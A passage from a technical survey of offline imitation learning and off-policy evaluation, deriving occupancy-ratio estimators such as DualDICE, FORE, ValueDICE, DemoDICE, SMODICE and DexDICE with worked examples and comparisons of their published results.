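Liu and colleagues show that, at any given step, the ratio for a pair is the average of the product ρ over all the logged histories that end in that pair. Averaging removes the variation between histories with the same endpoint. If the ratios and per-step weights are bounded and the occupancies satisfy a continuity condition, the variance grows no faster than T². Ratios can still give higher variance than whole-trajectory weights on short problems. In one two-step example, Liu and colleagues calculated a variance of 0.32 with exact ratios and 0.23 with whole-trajectory weights, because the errors at the two steps reinforced each other.

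*AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) turns the averaging into an estimator. For each visit to a state, it multiplies γ^t by the product of weights up to that visit, then fits a model to these numbers by least squares. The model's prediction for a state, times a known constant, estimates that state's ratio. On simulated control tasks with γ = 0.95, AVG-DICE had the lowest error in most cases, but it lost its lead when the discount factor changed without retuning. Most of the other ratio estimators did worse than a baseline that doesn't correct for the state distribution, which suggests that estimating ratios with neural networks is still fragile. AVG-DICE also needs the action probabilities of the policy that generated the log, which a log of human drivers does not include.

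### The balance condition

The table relied on knowing the transition probabilities. A learner with only a log can use a test that the correct ratio has to pass. Multiply the flow equation for dπ by any function f(s, a), sum over all pairs, and write the averages over dπ as weighted averages over the log:

E_D[w(s, a)(f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′))] = (1 − γ) E_0[f(s, a)]

E_D is an average over logged transitions (s, a, s′), with the next action a′ drawn from π. E_0 is an average over starting states, with the action also drawn from π. Everything in this balance condition except w is available offline. The condition doesn't involve a reward or πD, so the log can contain data from many unknown policies.

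If f is 1 in state A and 0 in state B, the right-hand side is 0.1. With the correct ratios, 0.753 of the weighted mass is in A and 0.726 of the weighted mass has A as its next state, so the left-hand side is 0.753 − 0.9 × 0.726 ≈ 0.1. With the weights π/πD, the left-hand side is 0.55 − 0.9 × 0.665 ≈ −0.05. The two sides differ, so we can tell that these weights are wrong without running the policy.

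### DualDICE

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, find the ratio by minimising a squared objective. Their derivation starts from a function x(s, a) and the quantity

½ E_D[x(s, a)²] − E_dπ[x(s, a)]

Each state-action pair contributes ½ dD x² − dπ x. Setting the derivative dD x − dπ to zero shows that the minimiser is the ratio x = dπ/dD. The objective can't be used offline in this form because its second term is an average over dπ.

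A change of variables removes that average. Define a new function ν by

ν(s, a) = x(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′, a′)]

This is the recursion for a value function, so ν is the value that π would have if x were the reward. The average of x over dπ is then the policy's normalised score under that reward, which equals (1 − γ) times the average value at the start. Substituting for x gives the DualDICE objective:

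J(ν) = ½ E_D[(ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)])²] − (1 − γ) E_0[ν(s, a)]

The expression inside the square is the Bellman residual of ν with zero reward. It equals x by construction, and the best x is the ratio w, so the Bellman residual of the minimising ν is w. In the two-state example, the minimiser has ν(A, stay) = 16.04, and its average over the policy's actions in A is 15.39. The residual is 16.04 − 0.9 × 15.39 ≈ 2.19, which matches the table.

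This also follows from the derivative of J. If ν minimises J, adding a small multiple of any function f to ν cannot lower J, so the derivative in the direction of f must be zero. Writing out that derivative gives the balance condition with the residual in place of w. Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019) point out this connection in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*.

One obstacle remains. The square contains an average over next states, and the log usually has only one next state for each pair. Squaring a single sample adds its variance to the result, which biases the objective whenever transitions are random. Nachum and colleagues use the identity ½x² = max_ζ (xζ − ½ζ²) to take the average out of the square:

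min_ν max_ζ E_D[(ν(s, a) − γ ν(s′, a′)) ζ(s, a) − ½ ζ(s, a)²] − (1 − γ) E_0[ν(s, a)]

At the solution, ζ equals the ratio. Finding it requires solving another adversarial training problem, with one network for ν and another for ζ, but this problem uses only logged transitions.

Nachum and colleagues compared DualDICE with an earlier method that fits the ratio through a temporal-difference error and requires the probabilities with which the logged actions were chosen. On Taxi, a small grid task where exact solutions are possible, the two were about equally accurate. On the control task Reacher, with neural networks, the earlier method was too unstable to learn anything, while DualDICE came close to the true values. DualDICE became more accurate as the policy that produced the log got closer to the target policy.

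DualDICE requires γ below 1 because the sum that defines ν may not converge without discounting. *GenDICE* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) instead minimises a divergence between the two sides of the flow equation, which also works at γ = 1. In that case, any multiple of the correct ratio, including zero, satisfies the equation, so GenDICE adds a penalty that makes w average 1 over the log.

### Minimax estimators and their critics

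Uehara and colleagues apply the balance condition directly in minimax weight learning (MWL), which looks for the w that minimizes the condition's largest violation over a class of test functions f, called critics. If the critics are the unit ball of a kernel space, the largest violation has a closed form, so no adversarial training is needed.

How many critics are needed depends on the purpose. To evaluate a policy under one reward r, it is enough for the class to contain Qπ, the policy's value function for r. By the Bellman recursion, Qπ(s, a) − γ Qπ(s′, a′) averages to r(s, a), so the violation for f = Qπ equals the error in the policy's estimated score.

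That guarantee can hold for weights that are far from the ratio. Uehara and colleagues show that a constant weight passes the test if Qπ is the only critic. In the two-state example, suppose the reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. The log's average reward is 0.55 and the policy's is 0.753, so a constant weight of 1.37 gives the right score. If the reward is 1 in B instead, the same weight gives 0.62, but the true value is 0.25. This doesn't matter for evaluation with a fixed reward, but an imitation learner would get a wrong answer as soon as its discriminator changed.

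The condition identifies the ratio itself only if every wrong candidate violates it for some critic. Uehara and colleagues prove that w is unique if the condition holds for all square-integrable functions and the log covers every pair (plus some technical assumptions). That class of functions is too large to be practical with finite data. In *Finite Sample Analysis of Minimax Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Uehara, Imaizumi and colleagues (2021) prove fast convergence for smaller classes under combinations of two kinds of assumption, realizability and completeness. Realizability means that the learner's class contains the true function. Completeness is more demanding. For the ratio, it means that the class of critics contains a multiple of the imbalance produced by every candidate w. These imbalances depend on the unknown transitions, so nobody can check the assumption from the log.

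If we make the critics rich enough to depend on a trajectory's whole history, MWL's solution becomes the product of per-step importance weights, and the variance again grows exponentially with the horizon.

### FORE: repeated updates in place of critics

Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, do without critics altogether. Their method, FORE, starts from a guess at the ratio and repeatedly pushes it through the flow equation. One update turns a guess w into

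(Bw)(s′, a′) = [(1 − γ) ρ0(s′) π(a′ | s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} w(s, a) dD(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′)] / dD(s′, a′)

The numerator is the weighted log, moved one step forward under π and mixed with the starting distribution. Dividing by the denominator turns the result back into a ratio. Van der Laan and Kallus call B the adjoint Bellman operator. It carries probability mass forward, whereas the ordinary Bellman recursion carries values backward from later states. B leaves only the true ratio unchanged. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) uses a regression online for a similar purpose, to estimate the current policy's occupancy from earlier policies' trajectories.

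In the two-state example, we start with w = 1 everywhere. The first update gives the weights π/πD, which correct only the latest action. Further updates also correct the state distribution, and the ratio for staying in A rises from 1.60 after the first update to 2.03, 2.15 and 2.18, converging to 2.19. The KL divergence between the reweighted log and dπ falls from 0.22 to 0.10 after one update and 0.008 after two.

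The updates converge because each one multiplies the KL divergence from the true distribution by at most γ. The proof compares the updates of any two guesses, w and v:

1. Both updates contain the same starting distribution with weight 1 − γ, and this part contributes no divergence.
2. The remaining parts, with weight γ, are the two reweighted logs after one step under π. Passing two distributions through the same random transition cannot increase their KL divergence.
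3. The divergence between two mixtures is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. The total is therefore at most γ times the divergence between w and v.

Setting v to the true ratio, which B leaves unchanged, gives the result.

#### Fitting each update from samples

A learner cannot compute Bw at each pair, because it does not know P. It can estimate the average of any function h under Bw, which is (1 − γ) E_0[h(s, a)] + γ E_D[w(s, a) h(s′, a′)]. That turns out to be enough to find the closest ratio, in KL divergence, of the form exp h, rescaled to average 1 over the log. The algorithm is:

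1. Start with w = 1 for every logged pair, and draw an action a′ from π at every logged next state s′.
2. With w fixed, find the function h that minimises ln E_D[exp h(s, a)] − (1 − γ) E_0[h(s, a)] − γ E_D[w(s, a) h(s′, a′)].
3. Set w to exp h, rescale it to average 1 over the log, and return to step 2.

Step 2 minimises a loss that is convex in h, with no opposing network. Gradient-boosted trees or neural networks can model h.

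#### Why realizability is enough

Step 2 introduces an error whenever the class of ratios does not contain Bw. Such errors can make similar algorithms diverge. One example is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), the standard method for estimating a policy's value function, which alternates between a Bellman update and a regression onto a class of functions. The update shrinks errors weighted by the policy's own distribution, but the regression minimizes errors weighted by the log's distribution. An error that is small under one weighting can be large under the other, so FQE can diverge even if the class contains the true value function. The usual remedy is to assume completeness, which here means that the class contains the Bellman update of every function in it.

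FORE avoids this conflict because the update and the fit both use KL divergence. Suppose the class contains the true ratio w*. For the classes van der Laan and Kallus consider, fitting obeys a version of Pythagoras' theorem: the divergence from Bw to w* is at least the divergence from Bw to its fit plus the divergence from the fit to w*. The fit is therefore at least as close to w* as Bw is. The update multiplies the divergence by at most γ, so each full round does too, even if the class doesn't contain the intermediate updates.

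If the class only approximates w*, the remaining error is proportional to the best approximation's divergence divided by 1 − γ. Finite data add an error that depends on the class's complexity. With d linear features and n transitions, this error scales roughly as d/n, up to logarithmic factors, and grows as 1/(1 − γ)².

"Realizability alone" refers to the choice of function class, and the theorem has other conditions. The log must cover the policy, the log-ratios must be bounded, and the functions h must form a convex set, which is true of linear models but generally not of neural networks. The true ratio must also be positive wherever the log has data. A deterministic policy violates this in any log that contains other actions, unless the learner first removes them. Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that the ratio may be harder to estimate than the value function when the policy is nearly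 deterministic.

#### Experiments

The first experiment adapts a classic seven-state example on which value estimation diverges. The true ratio is 15.8 in one state and 0.22 in the other six, so the policy spends 79% of its time in a state that makes up 5% of the log. With exact averages, FORE converged to the true ratio. The error of linear FQE grew by a factor of 2.1 each round, even though its function class contained the true value function. Weighting the FQE regression by FORE's ratio reduced that factor to 0.80.

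The second experiment used a continuous problem with Gaussian noise and up to 10,000 logged transitions. FORE, MWL and DualDICE all used the same class of ratios. At the largest sample size, the root-mean-square errors in the policy's estimated value over 300 repetitions were:

| Method | Value error |
|---|---|
| Minimax Q-function learning | 0.025 |
| FQE weighted by FORE's ratio | 0.052 |
| Rewards weighted by MWL's ratio | 0.319 |
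| Rewards weighted by FORE's ratio | 0.428 |
| Rewards weighted by DualDICE's ratio | 0.543 |
| Unweighted linear FQE | 41,800 |

FORE had the most accurate ratios at every sample size, but MWL's less accurate ratios gave better value estimates. As the constant weight of 1.37 showed, ratios can give an accurate value for one reward without being accurate across the whole distribution. Minimax Q-function learning, which Uehara and colleagues proposed alongside MWL, gave the best value estimates, but it fits a value function to a known reward and would have to be refitted whenever a discriminator changed.

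These experiments confirm the theory on problems built to satisfy its assumptions. In the Gaussian problem, for example, the true log-ratio was one of the three features available to the ratio estimators. The experiments don't show how FORE performs with a neural network on a task where nobody knows whether the function class contains the true ratio.

### When the log does not cover the policy

All of these estimators assume that the log contains every state-action pair the policy visits. Where it does not, the ratio is undefined. Van der Laan and Kallus's coverage-stopped FORE instead estimates the occupancy that the policy accumulates before it first reaches an uncovered pair. Each update discards the probability mass that lands outside the log, so the total mass m is below 1. The missing mass, 1 − m, is the expected value of γ^T, where T is the time of the first uncovered pair.

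The stopped occupancy gives bounds on the policy's value. Let V be the policy's average reward under dπ, and V_stop the part that it collects before stopping. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, then

V_stop + r_min (1 − m) ≤ V ≤ V_stop + r_max (1 − m)

For rewards that are never negative, V_stop is itself a lower bound.

In the toy road example, the log contains only expert driving, so counting stops when the policy first swerves. The mass m is therefore about 0.50, roughly the policy's discounted share of time on the road. If each step on the road earns 1 and each step in the ditch earns 0, the bounds on V are 0.50 and 1, and the true value is 0.50. The upper bound cannot be lowered because the log contains no evidence that swerving does harm. A learned reward such as ln(dE/dπ) has no lower limit, so an imitation learner would have to clip it before these bounds applied.

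In practice, the algorithm must estimate from samples which state-action pairs the log covers. In every round, it trains a classifier to distinguish logged pairs from the starting and next-step pairs that π produces, discards probability mass where the log has too little data, and caps very large ratios. The guarantee requires the class of classifiers to contain a good approximation to the correct cut-off for every candidate ratio, so this version again needs a condition much like completeness.

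Van der Laan and Kallus tested coverage-stopped FORE on problems where they varied how much of the policy's behaviour the log covered. In all 240 runs with incomplete coverage at each sample size, it estimated the stopped ratio more accurately than ordinary FORE or a version that capped the ratios afterwards. With 10,000 transitions, the median error was 0.03 for coverage-stopped FORE, 1.15 for ordinary FORE and 0.63 for the capped version. The comparison favours coverage-stopped FORE because the other two methods aren't designed to estimate the stopped occupancy. With full coverage, the stopped and ordinary versions performed about equally well.

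## The first view: reweight the logged data to match the expert

An offline learner could estimate the occupancy ratio of its current policy, train a discriminator on the reweighted log, update the policy and repeat. A shorter approach, used by several methods, is to rewrite the distance between dπ and dE so that it no longer contains an average over dπ, and then optimise it on logged transitions. The strongest argument for this view is that the rewriting can be exact, in which case the learner still minimises KL(dπ‖dE), as an online method with the reward ln(dE/dπ) does, but needs no new trajectories.

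### ValueDICE: removing the on-policy average

ValueDICE, by Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, applies DualDICE's change of variables to imitation. ("DICE" is short for distribution correction estimation.) The derivation starts from a formula by Donsker and Varadhan, which expresses the KL divergence as an optimisation over functions x(s, a):

−KL(dπ‖dE) = min_x { ln E_dE[exp x(s, a)] − E_dπ[x(s, a)] }

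Setting the derivative at each pair to zero shows that the best x is ln(dπ/dE), plus a constant that makes no difference. This is the usual log-ratio reward with its sign reversed. The second term still needs on-policy samples, so ValueDICE substitutes

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)]

where π chooses a′. As in DualDICE, ν is the value that π would have if x were the reward. Written out over time steps, the on-policy average becomes

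E_dπ[x(s, a)] = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t E[ν(s_t, a_t) − γ ν(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})]

The part subtracted at each step cancels the part added at the next one. Only the value at the start survives, and the average equals (1 − γ) E_0[ν(s, a)]. The learner then looks for the policy with the smallest divergence:

max_π min_ν { ln E_dE[exp(ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)])] − (1 − γ) E_0[ν(s, a)] }

The demonstrations supply the transitions and the starting states, and the learner can compute π's action probabilities at any of those states. It needs no separate discriminator or reinforcement learning step.

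The two-state example confirms the algebra. The learner stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, and the expert with probability 0.95 in A and 0.1 in B. Solving for ν gives an average of 4.62 at the start. Multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 0.462, which equals KL(dπ‖dE). In A, ν is 3.8 for staying and 8.1 for moving. In B, it is 10.2 for staying and 5.2 for moving. Because ν adds up future values of ln(dπ/dE), the policy should favour actions with low ν. It should therefore stay more often in A and less often in B, which brings it closer to the expert in both states.

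This works because the expert in the example takes every action with some probability. If π gives any probability to an action that the expert never takes, the divergence is infinite, and so is the exact solution for ν at that action. In practice, ν is a neural network with a penalty on steep gradients, which keeps it finite, so its values at such actions depend on extrapolation.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested ValueDICE offline on MuJoCo tasks with one expert trajectory as the only data. ValueDICE outperformed behaviour cloning, although both used the same policy regularisation. In their online tests, cloning usually failed with one trajectory but could match the expert with ten, so any advantage over cloning matters mainly when demonstrations are scarce.

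### Where the exactness breaks down

The objective is exact, but estimating it from samples introduces two biases. Training uses small batches, and the logarithm of a batch average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. The exponential creates the second bias because the logged data usually contain only one next state for each state-action pair. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledged both biases and found that the algorithm performed well without correcting them. However, they tested it in MuJoCo, where transitions are deterministic, so their results provide little evidence about environments where the next state is random.

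Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, also criticised the cancellation step. It assumes that a trajectory goes on forever, but training episodes end when a robot falls over or time runs out. If an episode stops at step T, the sum leaves behind the term

−(1 − γ) γ^T E[ν(s_T, a_T)]

With γ = 0.99, this term has 61% of the weight of the starting term in a 50-step episode and 0.004% in a 1,000-step episode, so the error is worst for policies that fail early. ValueDICE adds a special state for finished episodes, but Sun, Mahajan and colleagues point out that ν can be nonzero there. Their method, SoftDICE, drops the next-state value whenever an episode ends.

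They also object to how ValueDICE uses extra data. Its online version mixes 10% replay data into both the policy's and the expert's distributions and compares the mixtures. The divergence between the mixtures is at most 90% of the divergence between the original distributions and can be much less, so a small value does not guarantee that the policy closely matches the expert. This matters for approximate solutions, but the exact optimum doesn't change, because the mixtures are identical only if dπ equals dE.

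SoftDICE avoids the logarithm and exponential by replacing the KL divergence with the earth mover's distance. This distance is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, over all functions with bounded slope. Using it extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching from a fixed list of features to every such function. SoftDICE also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions at the expert's states.

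With a single trajectory and no other data, SoftDICE reached expert performance on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, three of the four MuJoCo tasks. No method reached it on the fourth, Walker2d, and cloning failed on all four. As training continued on Ant and HalfCheetah, ValueDICE's score fell sharply while SoftDICE's stayed near the expert's. Biased gradients may explain part of ValueDICE's decline, but SoftDICE without its randomness bonus declined in much the same way on Ant. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues tuned that bonus for SoftDICE but ran ValueDICE with its published settings, which favours their own method.

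ValueDICE's performance also depends on which algorithm trained the expert. In *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021) trained ValueDICE online on HalfCheetah with 20 trajectories from each of four kinds of expert. It learned quickly from the TRPO demonstrations in ValueDICE's own code repository, and did worse with experts trained by three other algorithms. Two of those algorithms produce deterministic policies, for which ratios of action probabilities can be infinite or undefined, but this can't fully explain the gap because the third, soft actor-critic, produces stochastic policies. The comparison covers only one task, but it suggests that ValueDICE's original results came from unusually favourable data.

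When ValueDICE and SoftDICE have only expert transitions, they train the policy only at states the expert visited. Li and colleagues later showed that ValueDICE reduces to behavioural cloning in this setting. A log of other behaviour gives reweighting methods additional transitions to train on.

### DemoDICE: a discriminator trained once

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, add a log of unknown quality and a penalty for straying from it. Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, who extend the method to transfer between different robots or simulators, give its objective as

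max_π { −KL(dπ‖dE) − α KL(dπ‖dD) }

where α is positive and dD is the distribution of all the data, including the demonstrations. The identity from the discussion of fixed discriminators turns −KL(dπ‖dE) into the policy's average of ln(dE/dD) minus KL(dπ‖dD), so the objective becomes

max_π { E_dπ[r(s, a)] − (1 + α) KL(dπ‖dD) }, where r = ln(dE/dD)

The reward r no longer depends on π, so a learner can train the discriminator just once to tell expert pairs from logged pairs. Used alone, this reward pushes the policy away from the log and past the expert's behaviour. The penalty cancels that push when its weight is exactly 1. DemoDICE uses a larger weight, 1 + α, which pulls the policy back towards the log.

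In the two-state example, the exact solutions for different penalty weights are:

| Weight on KL(dπ‖dD) | Probability of staying in A | Probability of staying in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed reward alone) | 1.00 | never visits B |
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.01 |
| 1 (α = 0) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1.05 (α = 0.05) | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 2 (α = 1) | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Only a weight of 1 recovers the expert's policy. A small α causes little error here, but at α = 1 the learned policy leaves A almost four times as often as the expert does, because the policy that generated the log leaves A half the time.

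#### From the objective to weighted cloning

The objective is not convex in the policy's action probabilities, but it is convex in the occupancy d. DemoDICE therefore searches over occupancies and imposes the flow equation as a constraint, with a multiplier ν(s) for each state. Collecting the terms that multiply d gives

A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

This has the form of an advantage: the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. For a fixed ν, the best occupancy weights each logged pair in proportion to exp(A/(1 + α)). Putting those weights back into the objective leaves a minimisation over ν alone:

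min_ν { (1 − γ) E_ρ0[ν(s)] + (1 + α) ln E_D[exp(A(s, a)/(1 + α))] }

The full algorithm is:

1. Train a discriminator on expert and logged pairs, and convert its output to r.
2. Find the function ν that minimises the convex objective.
3. Compute w = exp(A/(1 + α)) for every logged pair, rescaled to average 1.
4. Clone the log with these weights, by maximising E_D[w(s, a) ln π(a | s)].

The last step is weighted behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning except that a logged action with w = 3 counts three times as much as one with w = 1.

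This procedure avoids two problems. The policy does not appear until step 4, so a policy and a critic are not trained against each other. And because ν depends only on states, and step 2 evaluates it only at recorded ones, DemoDICE never has to estimate the value of an action missing from the log. Its objective still contains a logarithm and an exponential, so random transitions bias it much as they bias ValueDICE's.

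If dE were known exactly and α were 0, the value function would be unnecessary. The best ν would be constant, the weights would equal dE/dD, and the weighted log would reproduce the expert's data, so weighted cloning would give the same policy as cloning the expert. The value function matters because real demonstrations are few. Yue and colleagues note that the recorded frequencies usually don't satisfy the flow equation, so no policy could produce them. With α at 0, the optimisation finds the closest occupancy that some policy could produce.

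Suppose, for example, that the expert's only recorded trip follows a ring road, and many logged trips start on side streets. The value function is higher at junctions that lead to the ring road, so logged turns towards the ring road gain weight even though the expert never demonstrated them. This works only if the discriminator gives streets the expert never used a low but finite reward, because the exact ratio would make their reward minus infinity.

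#### Disputes over the penalty and the weights

Researchers disagree most about the penalty. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* argues that matching a poor log too closely makes the policy overly conservative, and its method, RelaxDICE, relaxes the penalty. Yue and colleagues reply that RelaxDICE's objective is still biased. The table supports the concern about matching a poor log too closely, since every α above 0 moves the policy away from the expert, and a worse log moves it further.

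Other researchers use neither a value function nor an offline reinforcement learning step. In *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) weight the cloning loss by a discriminator's output. But weights based only on resemblance to the expert don't account for where an action leads. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) argues that when expert demonstrations are scarce, such methods waste useful behaviour that looks different from those demonstrations. The turns towards the ring road are an example.

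### SMODICE: matching states without expert actions

Videos and position records often show where an expert went but not which controls it used. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced SMODICE, a method for matching only the expert's distribution of states. The demonstrations define the target distribution, and the logged data show which actions lead to those states.

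The same KL identity holds for states:

KL(dπ(s)‖dE(s)) = E_dπ[ln(dD(s)/dE(s))] + KL(dπ(s)‖dD(s))

SMODICE replaces the last term with KL(dπ(s, a)‖dD(s, a)), which is at least as large. This gives an upper bound on the true distance, which the learner can minimise with the same sequence of discriminator, value function and weighted cloning. The gap between the bound and the true distance is the average divergence of π's action probabilities from the log's. The bound therefore penalises a policy for using actions that are rare in the log, even if the policy reaches all the right states.

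SMODICE also allows divergences other than KL. With the χ² divergence, the weights grow linearly with the advantage instead of exponentially, so a few large values are less likely to dominate training. The derivation assumes that the log contains every state the expert visits.

Ma and colleagues tested SMODICE with one expert trajectory, with the actions removed. For four MuJoCo tasks, the logged data combined at most 200 expert trajectories with about a million transitions from random behaviour. SMODICE reached or nearly reached expert performance on all four, and did about as well as DemoDICE, which saw the expert's actions. It did better than DemoDICE on a maze task and a kitchen task. ORIL, which used the same state discriminator with a standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to learn some tasks and did worse than SMODICE on all the others except the maze. A fixed discriminator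 can evidently be useful, but the results also depend heavily on the method that turns its rewards into a policy.

Matching states also allows the expert to have a different body from the learner. In one test, a four-legged robot learned to perform at expert level using a single trajectory from a robot with shortened front legs.

### ReCOIL and DILO: matching mixtures

SMODICE minimises a bound, and DemoDICE's penalty shifts the optimum. Another way to use a log is to mix it into both sides of the comparison, as ValueDICE did with replay data:

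min_d D( β d + (1 − β) dD ‖ β dE + (1 − β) dD )

D is a divergence and β lies between 0 and 1. The optimum is still d = dE, and the calculation uses logged data without a separately trained discriminator. ReCOIL applies this idea to state-action pairs, but it trains a value function and a policy adversarially.

*A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) introduces DILO, which replaces state-action pairs with pairs of consecutive states, since these carry information about the missing action. With flow constraints chosen to suit these pairs, the problem reduces to a single minimisation over a function V(s, s′), which represents the long-run usefulness of moving from s to s′. The learner then clones the logged actions, weighting each by exp(τ V(s, s′)), where τ controls how strongly it favours the best transitions.

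Sikchi and colleagues compared the methods on 24 datasets, using one expert trajectory as the demonstration for each. The scores below are scaled so that random behaviour is near 0 and a reference expert is near 100. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy. Cloning and ReCOIL had access to the expert's actions, but SMODICE and DILO did not.

| Task and log | Cloning the log | SMODICE | ReCOIL | DILO | Expert |
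|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, random + 200 expert trajectories | 0.9 | 108.4 | 102.2 | 108.4 | 106.9 |
| Ant, random + 30 expert trajectories | 35.4 | −8.9 | 67.1 | 117.5 | 130.8 |
| Walker2d, medium + 200 expert trajectories | 72.8 | 3.1 | 108.5 | 77.2 | 106.9 |
| Hopper, medium + 30 expert trajectories | 46.9 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 111.3 |
| Hammer, human + 30 expert trajectories | 122.6 | 0.4 | 125.2 | 117.5 | 125.7 |
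| Kitchen, partial demonstrations | 45.5 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 43.0 | 75.0 |

Cloning only the single demonstration never scored above 17 on any dataset, so the log clearly helps. Sophisticated reweighting helps less consistently. The better reweighting methods succeed when most of the log is random and cloning all of it fails, but cloning everything can match or beat them when the log is mostly competent behavior.

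On Walker2d, SMODICE matched the expert when the rest of the log was random but, oddly, collapsed when the rest was better. Sikchi and colleagues attribute similar failures, on logs with few expert trajectories and on high-dimensional tasks, to overfitted discriminators. DILO, which doesn't use a discriminator, also did better than SMODICE on a physical robot arm playing air hockey. Learning from 400 expert trajectories, it returned a moving puck in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for SMODICE.

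### DexDICE: staying within the data without copying it

A KL penalty limits how often a policy takes each action. If the log comes from a slow, careful driver, the penalty makes the learner slow as well as careful. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) separates slowness from care in a problem with two sets of demonstrations. One set is safe but possibly slow, and the other performs well but may be unsafe. A larger unlabelled log shows how the environment responds.

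DexDICE minimises KL(d‖dP), where dP is the distribution of the high-performing demonstrations, but restricts the policy to state-action pairs that the safe expert might use, regardless of how often the expert uses them. The method trains two discriminators against the unlabelled log. One supplies the reward ln(dP/dD), and the other scores how closely each pair resembles the safe demonstrations. Pairs that score above a threshold count as safe, and the threshold rejects roughly the lowest-scoring 1% of the safe demonstrations. A multiplier λ then increases the weight of every accepted pair by a factor of e^λ before weighted cloning.

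Seo and colleagues tested it on 38 simulated tasks, with ten trajectories in each set of demonstrations. They called a method safe on a task if its average cost stayed within a preset limit:

| Method | Tasks on which it was safe | Tasks on which it was the best safe method |
|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 |
| DemoDICE, safe demonstrations as the log | 32 | 9 |
| DemoDICE, full unlabelled log | 12 | 5 |

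DemoDICE was about as safe as DexDICE when its only log was the safe demonstrations, but it earned lower average returns in all three task groups. One would expect this if the KL penalty makes the policy copy the safe expert's slowness.

An experiment on a wheeled robot gave results in the same direction. An operator recorded 114 joystick runs around two obstacles, and labelled ten as fast and ten as cautious. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took 16.9 seconds on average and never came unsafely close to an obstacle. A policy cloned from the cautious runs succeeded eight times and took 36.0 seconds. DemoDICE with the full log also succeeded eight times, in 15.9 seconds, and spent 0.69% of its time too close to obstacles. Ten trials are too few to show that a method with ten successes is more reliable than one with eight.

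Seo and colleagues proved that, under several assumptions about the data and the discriminator, an ideal policy confined to the estimated safe region will, with high probability, make no unsafe visits. Weighted cloning does not produce that ideal policy because it fits a Gaussian distribution, which gives some probability to every action, including unsafe ones. Checking each action before executing it reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it, because the robot may reach a state where no action is safe.

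### Learning from examples of what to avoid

Some logs include behaviour that someone has labelled as bad, such as traffic violations or wrong diagnoses. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, estimate occupancy corrections for a policy that imitates the log with the non-preferred behaviour excluded. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, object that this makes the result depend on the quality of the unlabelled data. Their method, ContraDICE, uses good demonstrations with distribution dG and bad ones with distribution dB:

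min_d { KL(d‖dG) − α KL(d‖dB) }

Rewarding distance from the bad data could make the problem non-convex. Hoang and colleagues prove that it stays convex for α up to 1, because the objective equals

(1 − α) KL(d‖dD) − E_d[ln(dG/dD) − α ln(dB/dD)]

The two discriminators supply a fixed reward, and 1 − α is the weight on the penalty for departing from the log. Raising α puts more weight on avoiding bad behaviour and less on staying close to the data. At α = 1 the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary offline reinforcement learning with the reward ln(dG/dB). The unpenalised reward ln(dE/dD) is this case with the entire log labelled as bad behaviour.

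## The second view: generate the missing trajectories with a learned model

Logged transitions can also be used to train a simulator. Supervised learning on the recorded triples (s, a, s′) produces a model P̂(s′ | s, a) of the environment, and the learner can run its current policy in this model as often as needed. The rest of the adversarial loop stays the same.

Unlike reweighting, a model can produce state-action pairs that nobody recorded, which helps if the model generalises well and does harm if it doesn't. In the two-state example, where each action always has the same outcome in a given state, four logged transitions (one per state-action pair) determine the model, and GAIL could then find the expert's policy by training in it. On the toy road, a log with a few trips into the ditch would be enough to fit a model in which cars never leave the ditch. Simulated runs of a swerving policy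 would end there, and the discriminator would learn to penalise them. If the log contains only expert driving, the model's prediction of what follows a swerve is a guess.

### CAMERON: a generator and short rollouts

Jarboui and Perchet's algorithm, CAMERON, alternates between training a discriminator and training a policy, as GAIL does. They could not simulate whole trajectories, because each prediction starts from the previous one and the errors accumulate. They considered simulated runs ("rollouts") usable for at most 10 steps, but their tasks last up to 1,000, so they needed another way to sample the states that a policy reaches later.

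They started from C-learning, a method that Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2020. For a given state s, let f(x | s) be the distribution of the state-action pairs x that the policy visits after s, with later pairs discounted. C-learning trains a classifier C(x | s) to tell draws from f apart from random logged pairs. As with any such classifier, C/(1 − C) then estimates the ratio f(x | s)/dD(x). The log contains no draws from f, but f obeys a recursion much like the flow equation:

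f(x | s) = (1 − γ) P(the next pair is x) + γ E[f(x | s′)]

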